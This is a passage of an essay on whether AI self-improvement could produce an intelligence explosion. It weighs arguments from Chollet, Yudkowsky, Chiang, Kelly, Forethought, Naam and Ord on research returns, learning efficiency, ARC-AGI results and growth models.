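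Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts this reasoning but thinks that the effect is small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates it with invented numbers:

1. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026.
2. With the 2025 methods, matching the new model would have taken 10²⁶. The company therefore reports a gain of about 3.3 times.
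3. To remove the effect of scale, the company tries the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching that smaller model with the 2025 methods would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the real gain is 2.5 times.

Davidson argues that companies compare their methods every few months, so training runs don't grow enough between measurements to distort the results much. In this example, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter. It would lower an estimate of the returns to research by the same proportion, which matters if the estimate is only slightly above the threshold of 1. The true correction could be larger or smaller, and only the companies have the data to calculate it. Estimates that cover a decade, during which training runs grew enormously, need a much larger correction.

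Progress in the past year is harder to explain by scale. Epoch AI notes that capability has risen without much growth in training compute and thinks better data is a more likely reason. Anthropic's small training runs in 2026 fit this pattern.

### People learn from far fewer words

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, was asked why superintelligence might still not exist in 2036. O'Neill said it depends on how far the present recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Nobody knows how good that learner would be, but the human brain provides one point of comparison.

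Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in thirty years. According to Patel and Han, leading models learn from hundreds of trillions of tokens, each a word or part of one. At three quarters of a word per token, even 100 trillion tokens is more than 200,000 times as much text as the person takes in. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data in recent years. Developers seem instead to have given them much broader and better data.

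The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because people also learn by seeing and acting, inherit a brain that evolution has already shaped, and know fewer subjects than a leading model. But these differences can't easily explain the entire gap of five orders of magnitude, which suggests that much better learning methods exist.

The gap in computation is far smaller. Cannell estimates that a person's learning takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations, which would mean that a model trained with 10²⁶ uses ten to a thousand times as many. If the model is about as capable as a person, the brain shows that training compute could fall by that factor. Any further reduction would need a learner more efficient than the brain.

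Yudkowsky's example of a more efficient learner is AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of training. Cannell replies that AlphaZero, trained on 5,000 of Google's AI chips, played far more games than any person could in a lifetime. Go is also so simple that a small, fast network suits it better than a brain does. A reader objected that AI has beaten the best human players at Dota 2, a video game much more complicated than Go. But OpenAI's Dota system also played the equivalent of many human lifetimes, so it supports Cannell's point about the amount of training data.

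### AI's mathematical discoveries as a test

Nobody has found a great insight, and Cannell infers from this that none remains. Two results from 2026 test that inference in a related field, the design of algorithms.

Training a neural network largely consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method for two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to eventually reach 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. The following month it released a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

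| Exponent | Operations for *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 trillion | Standard method |
| 2.37 | 3 billion | Best known before 2026 |
| 2.25 | 1 billion | Best possible |
| 2 | 100 million | Proved impossible |

The other result concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the number of steps any method needs grows essentially as the square of the list's length. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted this by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The paper develops a proof that an Anthropic model produced.

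In both cases, an AI found something that able people had missed in decades of searching. Cannell therefore overstates how strongly a long human search suggests that nothing is left to find, especially when the question is what a better researcher would discover.

But an important insight can have almost no practical value. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the work for a list of a billion numbers. To halve the work, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The matrix result could matter more, but its exponent also leaves out constant factors, which were so large in the methods behind the old record of 2.37 that nobody used them in practice. Until someone runs the new method on matrices of ordinary size, the table shows only that a saving in training costs is theoretically possible.

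The lower bound from November rules out a still lower exponent that would let matrix multiplication at this size use a tenth of the computation. Arguments for foom can no longer count on that gain, because even a far more intelligent AI could not find such an algorithm. But the bound applies to only one operation, and designers can use networks that need fewer multiplications, such as a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token.

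It is less clear how well success in mathematics predicts success in AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that work and can test whether they do. Many advances come from persistence and combining known ideas, and current systems are good at both.

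Patel's example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Researchers already knew about its core mechanism, attention, which lets a network relate distant words directly. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier. If so, the field overlooked one of its most valuable ideas for two years. But that delay is short compared with the decades in mathematics, and it fits Cannell's view that software usually catches up with hardware quickly.

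## Does intelligence depend on things an AI cannot speed up?

Better chips and algorithms would achieve little if intelligence depended mainly on things outside the machine, such as a body, a culture or a long education. François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, made this case in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In December 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published his passage-by-passage response, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

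### No free lunch

Chollet begins by denying that general intelligence exists. He argues that intelligence is specialized, so an octopus is good at being an octopus, a Go program at playing Go, and a person at being human. Like Yampolskiy, he cites the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no method beats random guessing across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky uses coin flips to show why the words "all possible" matter. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, the best prediction after a thousand heads in a row is still a 50% chance of heads, so nobody in such a world could learn anything.

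In a world with patterns, some methods do better than others. Laplace's rule of succession assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, and that every possible bias is equally likely at the start. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the chance of another head as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

The table compares it with a method that expects no pattern and one that always predicts 73%.

| Flips so far | No pattern expected | Always 73% | Laplace's rule |
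|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 4 heads | 50% | 73% | 83% |
| 150 heads, 75 tails | 50% | 73% | 67% |
| 1,000 heads | 50% | 73% | 99.9% |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated 100 times | 50% | 73% | 33% |

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule soon predicts almost as well as the fixed method, and it does much better with most other coins. But in the last row, a person would see a pattern that Laplace's rule can't detect, and would be nearly certain that the next flip is heads. A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed method, even though none of them has an advantage across all possible sequences.

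This reply succeeds. Chollet is right that evolution fitted human abilities to human life, but the same abilities got people to the Moon. A commenter in a forum discussion of Chollet's essay adds that a superintelligent machine only has to outperform people in this universe, so it doesn't matter that it would be helpless in a random one.

### Bodies and upbringing

Chollet next imagines a human brain in the body of an octopus. The brain is adapted to hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head, so it might not survive more than a few days. He adds that children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. He concludes that improving only the brain cannot make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt cannot raise a factory's output.

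Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience, but denies that it must need a lot. People learn to drive cars and fly aircraft, though they did not evolve to do either. Isolated children fail to develop because human brains rely on company. Children almost always had company, so there was little selection for brains that could develop without it, but an engineer might be able to build a mind that could. Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human Go players after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games.

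Chollet's logic is sound, but simulation can make some kinds of learning much faster. AlphaZero played more games of Go in three days than a person could play in a lifetime. An AI studying how cells age, however, would have to wait for the cells to age. AI research falls between the two, because small tests run quickly but large training runs take months. Chollet's argument is therefore a claim about how much slow experiments would delay an AI.

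### Geniuses and chimpanzees

Chollet argues that if the brain determined what people could achieve, those with exceptional IQs would solve supposedly unsolvable problems and take over the world, but they don't. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have known only one language, with fewer than 5,000 words, and would never have learned to read.

Yudkowsky replies that human brains are too similar to settle the question. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than average, and it couldn't have contained a complex new mechanism. If such a mechanism needed ten parts, and half the population inherited each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. That is too few for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex mechanisms are therefore nearly universal within a species, and people share the same basic design and differ only in details.

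Chimpanzees live on the same planet as humans and share about 95% of their genetic material with them, but only humans have built rockets. Anyone who thinks that surroundings limit intelligence has to explain why humans got so far ahead in the same surroundings.

Chollet could answer, as Cannell does, that culture made the difference. But a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn to read, so the brain determines how much culture an animal can absorb. The comparison is good evidence that a better brain can make a vast difference. It is much weaker evidence that the difference would appear quickly, because people lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone invented writing.

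### One mind against a civilisation

Chollet also argues that no individual has ever built an intelligence greater than their own, and that doing so takes a civilisation, with its billions of brains, its books and its computers. He expects civilisation to produce superhuman AI eventually, but thinks that such an AI, like a person, could not build something more intelligent than itself.

Yudkowsky points out that this argument needs a general rule that no single system can get much further on a problem than civilisation has. Chess and Go programs break that rule. He also argues that joining a thousand brains by speech and writing doesn't produce a thousand times as much thought. He cites a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who planned their moves together online, led by four chess masters.

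These examples are all board games, which one person can master. Nobody could master everything that goes into an AI chip, so Chollet's argument is stronger there. But modern language models learn from a large share of what people have written, so they start with much of the culture that Chollet says lies outside the brain.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes the argument about civilisation in a *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). He imagines an AI with the ability of an average programmer that does a hundred years of work in one year. At a thousand lines of code per day of work, it could write almost all of Windows XP, but it might never have the idea needed to build a better AI. Chiang thinks real innovation requires a large population. Only one person in several thousand earns a doctorate in physics, so getting one AI physicist might take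 several thousand human-level AIs.

That last step is a mistake, because a developer who has one AI physicist can copy it. Chiang is more convincing about variety. James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, made none of the major breakthroughs that followed in DNA research, and fast copies of the two might not have made them either.

### Does steady science reflect unchanging brains?

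Chollet argues from history that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, and that medicine has progressed linearly for decades. One reason he gives is that researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields as knowledge grows. In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that improving one part of a system usually makes another part the bottleneck.

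Chollet also claims that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky answers that the world economy does. This refutes the claim as stated but does little to support an intelligence explosion, since an economy growing 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been steady. He blames bureaucracy and the limits of human brains, since every new scientist has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas an AI could copy what another already knows. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, AI might progress only about 50 times faster, because experiments would still need computing power. That would still be a huge change, and his guess conflicts with Chollet's claim that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in AI design.

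History can't settle this, because brains hardly changed throughout the period. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of science is proportional to the square root of (quality of tools × quality of brains). If tools became 100 times better and brains stayed the same, science would move only ten times faster. If both became 100 times better, it would move 100 times faster. A historian who saw only the first case might conclude that science resists acceleration, even though unchanged brains were holding it back. Chollet's own principle about bottlenecks makes unchanged brains a plausible cause of the steady pace.

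But the same record would appear if discoveries became harder to make, as economists' measurements of declining research productivity suggest. In that case, better brains would face diminishing returns too. Whether progress counts as linear also depends on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings.

### The compiler that improves itself once

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. Chiang describes a programmer who has a slow compiler, CompilerZero, and writes the code for a better one.

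| Program | What translated its code | Programs it produces | Its own speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompilerZero | Another compiler | Slow | Slow |
| CompilerOne | CompilerZero | Fast | Slow |
| CompilerTwo | CompilerOne | Fast | Fast |
| Next attempt | CompilerTwo | Fast | Fast (a copy of CompilerTwo) |

The compiler improves itself once and then stops. Compilers have become far better since the 1960s, but Chiang notes that human programmers made all of that progress.

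The process stops because every version after CompilerZero comes from the same source code, and a compiler can't rewrite that code. Yampolskiy's self-optimizing program stalls for much the same reason. An AI that writes new code is more like the programmer than the compiler.

Whether each rewrite would lead to another is a separate question. Chiang suggests that someone with an IQ of 300 might only be able to raise other people's IQs to 200, which would be remarkable but would end the process. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blogger's reply, proposes smaller steps, such as going from 300 to 301, repeated fifty times. Each step is more plausible, but the argument still depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

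Chiang also doubts that people could improve a mind they don't understand. Biologists have mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still can't fully explain its behaviour. The blogger answers that developers already build networks they don't understand and improve them by adding computation. The progress of language models since 2021 strongly supports this reply.

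Chiang also wants evidence that a system can improve its performance on every kind of task without limit, because compilers have not combined generality with better-than-human performance. The compiler for Halide, a language made only for image processing, can match or beat human programmers, but it is too specialised to compile itself. General-purpose compilers can compile themselves but have trouble matching people. However, a large, finite improvement over human generality would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

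### More than one scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence has no single scale. He points out that squirrels remember the locations of thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Because every design involves trade-offs, he expects AIs to differ from people and no single AI to be better at everything. Hoffmann (2023), in *Fighting human hubris*, uses octopuses and machine-learning systems as examples to argue against treating human intelligence as the standard.

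Kelly may be right about the scale, but trade-offs constrain only designs with similar resources and technology. A modern phone takes better photographs than many digital cameras of the 1990s and does arithmetic faster than calculators from that decade. More importantly, an intelligence explosion requires an AI that keeps getting better at designing AI, and that AI could be very bad at other tasks.

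Kelly also argues that every kind of intelligence must be finite and asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. Chess and Go programs show that people were far below the maximum in those games. His better argument is against "thinkism", the belief that thought alone solves problems. He says physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. An AI that does AI research needs experiments too, but most of them run on computers.

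### What uneven AI systems show

Chollet later devised the ARC-AGI tests, which ask AI systems to solve unfamiliar puzzles. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best official score for a leading model rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July.

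Much higher scores soon followed, but they depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets the model keep notes, and a provider adapter also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
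|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Chollet was therefore right that a mind's abilities depend on its surroundings. But here the surroundings are software, which developers can change quickly. Zeng and colleagues wrote a harness that makes the model express each game's rules as a program and check it against what happens. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, went from 13% to 95% on the public games with no change to the model. Part of the gain may come from replaying games with low scores and keeping the better result. Even so, a self-improving AI could also improve its surroundings.

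The scores also count against the view that each intelligence suits only one kind of problem. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels, and invented its own shorthand for the rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch, so the finer details may have changed. According to Faisal, the organisers think AI relied on the same skills, such as planning and exploration, for its recent proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

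This suggests that skills transfer between domains, but a direct test would train a model in one domain and measure the effect in another. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) comes somewhat closer. Its system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with no training on the test games, learning their rules only from its observations and notes. But Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices, so the system still took a good deal of engineering for this kind of test.

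AI's present abilities are also as uneven as Kelly would expect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, but did badly at two-dimensional puzzle games. No leading model had got past the first level of one game. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels after OpenAI changed two settings so that it retained its earlier reasoning. In an interview with Poggio Lab, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas calls such models "certainly jagged" but still considers them generally intelligent. Unevenness could slow self-improvement if people had to do the parts of research that AI does badly. But this gap closed within months, so an AI's weakness at a task today is poor evidence that the weakness will last.

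### Chollet's later position

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet looks for a definition of intelligence that allows comparisons between AI systems and people. ARC Prize now defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is easier to defend than the 2017 claim that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to the news site The Decoder, Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

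In a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". That year, The Decoder reported that leading models scored between 0 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. The winning entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25%. Chollet's claim may still be true, because it concerned only pretraining and the newer systems also use other methods. But AI learned to solve unfamiliar puzzles despite the plateau he saw. ARC Prize is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

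In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a post in which Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is how efficiently a system turns experience into general knowledge. Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, and a nearly round ball can't get much rounder. Towell takes him to mean that human intelligence is already close to the limit.

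Towell disputes this view, using the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that human brains may be nearly optimal, but only for the kinds of problems our ancestors faced. People can consider only about seven things at once, even with a notebook. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, handles thousands of interacting parts. But AlphaFold learned from a large database of known proteins, so it is better evidence for the value of a different design than for a better conversion ratio.

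Chollet's bound would also leave an AI other ways to improve. A thousand copies of an AI that learned as efficiently as a person but ran a hundred times faster would do 100,000 years' worth of thinking in a year. Chollet treats speed and memory as separate from intelligence and argues that people can mostly get the same advantages from tools, but no tool could let a thousand human researchers do that much thinking in a year.

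## Do new ideas get harder to find fast enough to stop the loop?

Even a thousand copies of an AI researcher would make slow progress if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised this objection, which they called the complexity brake, in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 essay for *Technology Review*. The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves thought that human-level AI would require a detailed scientific account of human thought, so they doubted that a singularity would arrive by 2045, the date the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted.

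Developers have since built highly capable language models without any such account, so that part of the argument looks weaker now. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert still expects a complexity brake to slow the development of advanced systems, even as AI becomes central to it. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that adding agents and computation will bring more waste and repetition, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

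### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper showed that the chip industry kept Moore's law going only by employing ever more researchers. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, progress per researcher halved about every 13 years.

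These figures don't show that a self-improvement loop would fade, because a self-improving AI gains researchers as it improves. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling therefore took only about 14% more effort than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would have given the industry twice as many researchers for a task that was 14% harder, so progress would have accelerated.

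For the economy as a whole, by contrast, the same study's estimates imply that each doubling of productivity takes more than eight times as much research effort as the last, so twice as many researchers would be far too few to achieve the next doubling in the same time. A software loop could resemble either case.

### The standard model

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use an example to compare how fast research problems get harder with how fast the number of AI researchers grows. They imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs.

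If every doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 6 and 18 papers. With 1, 2 and then 4 AIs writing them, these doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If every doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this second pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would take only eight months in total.

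Economists usually work with an equation that Jones introduced in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is software efficiency, *L* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 52% faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate a fixed team can achieve falls by about 19% if β is 0.3 and by about 46% if β is 0.9.

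While people do the research, *L* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, *L* is the number of copies that the hardware can run, which rises in proportion to *A*. If the hardware stays the same, the percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

*A*^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table is based on the assumptions that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes one month, the fast end of Forethought's rough guess for the doubling time when AI first automates the research.

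| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.81 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 4.7 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 5.2 months | 20 months | 23 years |

The loop in the last column starts fast and then fades. At the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for recent software progress, a thousandfold gain would take almost four years, and the fading loop would get there sooner. But it would take 23 years to reach a millionfold gain, which would take less than eight years at the sixfold rate. Even the accelerating loop takes months, so it isn't foom in Cannell's sense.

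Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on *r*, but how sharply it does so also depends on λ. Forethought sets λ to 1 in its projections, so with *r* at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, though software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. With the same *r* but λ at 0.6, each doubling would take only about 20% longer than the last.

### Estimates of the returns to research

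History gives a way to estimate *r* before AI takes over the research. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Epoch AI has applied more elaborate versions of this method to several kinds of software, and Forethought reports its central estimates:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
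| Linear programming (a type of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of the five to leading AI systems. The plausible range of *r* for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are consistent with a loop that either accelerates or fades. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that *r* is at least as high for language models.

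The image-recognition estimate measures effort by counting researchers, so it would be wrong if their average ability had changed. It also concerns the computation needed to train a system, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the computation needed to use one. More efficient training could still help indirectly, by letting the company train a more capable model.

Forethought adjusts for what the historical figures leave out. Counting improvements made after the main training run might double *r*, and so might counting gains in ability that efficiency figures miss. Forethought's best guess is then 1 to 4. It lowers this range to 0.5–2 because past researchers got more computing power every year and a software-only loop would not. Each adjustment is a judgement and could by itself move *r* across the threshold.

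Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect newer figures for language models. They assume that research effort has tripled each year, because staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips grew about 3.3-fold. The values of *r* below combine that assumption with the estimates of software progress that the paper lists.

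| What the estimate of software progress covers | Gain per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row. The last row may overstate the returns, because it divides the latest gains by a tripling of effort, and effort has recently grown faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coders had risen a hundredfold in six months, and that work may have helped produce the latest gains.

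A small error in either growth rate could therefore reverse the forecast. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that the loop must stop because new ideas get harder to find, but not to show that the loop would accelerate.

### Is today's loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam, who argued in 2014 that designing minds might get steeply harder, now bases his case on measurements. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology, but he doesn't expect an intelligence explosion any time soon. He acknowledges that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

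Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, the strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

1. the returns to research, *r*;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three quantities is above 1. The paper sets the returns to research at 1. It measures capability on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, and estimates the third quantity at 6.5. The second must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differ by one point.

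The paper then estimates how much each point now adds to engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the leading models of February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger, which is much less than Naam's figure.

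Much of the difference could come from labour's share of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues warn that research speeds up less than the tasks people do with AI, because it also needs other inputs, such as computing power. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain for engineers raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, and the loop is about five times too weak. If the engineers' true gain is twofold, the loop is about eleven times too weak. On these assumptions, Naam's range is reasonable, and the paper's 9% is too optimistic about the present loop.

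But people still do much of the work in the present loop. In the standard model, full automation makes research effort proportional to software efficiency, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The second and third quantities then multiply to 1, and the condition becomes *r* > 1 again. A loop that is far too weak to sustain itself while AI only assists could therefore become strong enough once AI does all the work. Naam's figure is good evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation.

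An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If AI had not helped for the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight, each of those eight would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the value of a point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

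Naam also sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far, but that depends on how progress is measured. Progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another, as with chess ratings, and Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that researchers have no agreed way to decide which scale is right. This problem doesn't affect the 15% threshold in the same way, because stretching the capability scale changes the second and third quantities in opposite directions and leaves their product unchanged.

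A broad index could also miss the progress that matters most. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broader abilities the economy needs. Progress could accelerate in the narrow abilities but not in the broad ones. Two months after Naam's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic released figures that showed pretraining loss falling much faster since early 2026. The figures don't prove that AI caused the change, but they make it harder to argue that progress isn't accelerating.

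The calculation also leaves out the revenue that more capable AI earns, which pays for more chips and data. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that feedback from other industries and the wider economy can make up for diminishing returns in research. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI takes over all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. But according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, if the combined feedback is only slightly above the threshold, explosive growth may take many decades to appear in economic output.

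### Ord and the infinite curve

In the standard model, setting β to 0.3 gives infinite software efficiency after 5.3 months. Nobody expects this, and Ord asks what it would take for a real process even to approach it.

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite gain, so the total gain by that date is finite, however fast the gains grow. Growth to infinity in finite time therefore requires the time per round to shrink towards zero.

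Each round of improvement has to shorten quickly enough for progress to become infinite in a finite time. Ord cites a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which the chips are infinitely fast. If the rounds instead took 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on (two years divided by the number of the round), they would still shrink towards zero, but their sum would grow without limit, so the chips would never become infinitely fast.

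Ord proves that improvement becomes unbounded in finite time if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains add up to more than any fixed limit. The gains can shrink from one generation to the next, as long as their total still grows without bound.

Between exponential growth and growth to infinity lies a class that the standard equation leaves out. One example is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

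which has the same form as the more explosive reading of Felten's chess data. If *A* starts at about 2.7, it reaches 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three. It outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date. Such growth looks like a rare exception in continuous models. Ord argues that it becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth once a model includes the length of each round.

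This result counts much more against literally infinite growth than against an intelligence explosion. If each doubling in the table's accelerating loop needs a new generation of AI that takes at least a week to produce, the eighth doubling and every later one take a week each. Growth is then only exponential, but a millionfold gain takes about seven months, compared with a little over five without that minimum. If the minimum is a month, the same gain takes twenty months. The outcome depends on how short a round of improvement can get, which Ord notes could range from seconds for changes to the software around a model to decades for a new chip-making technology.

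Ord's result also limits what we can conclude from a measured *r*. Whether a curve goes to infinity depends on its entire future course, so a measurement over one stretch can't settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues give a practical reason why a loop might cross the threshold only briefly. Suppose a training method has two parts that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that part infinitely efficient, the total computation only halves. Progress would speed up while that part improved, then stall until AI learned to improve the other.

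AI could cause trouble even without an unusual growth curve. Ord observes that if automated research ran ten times as fast as human research, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

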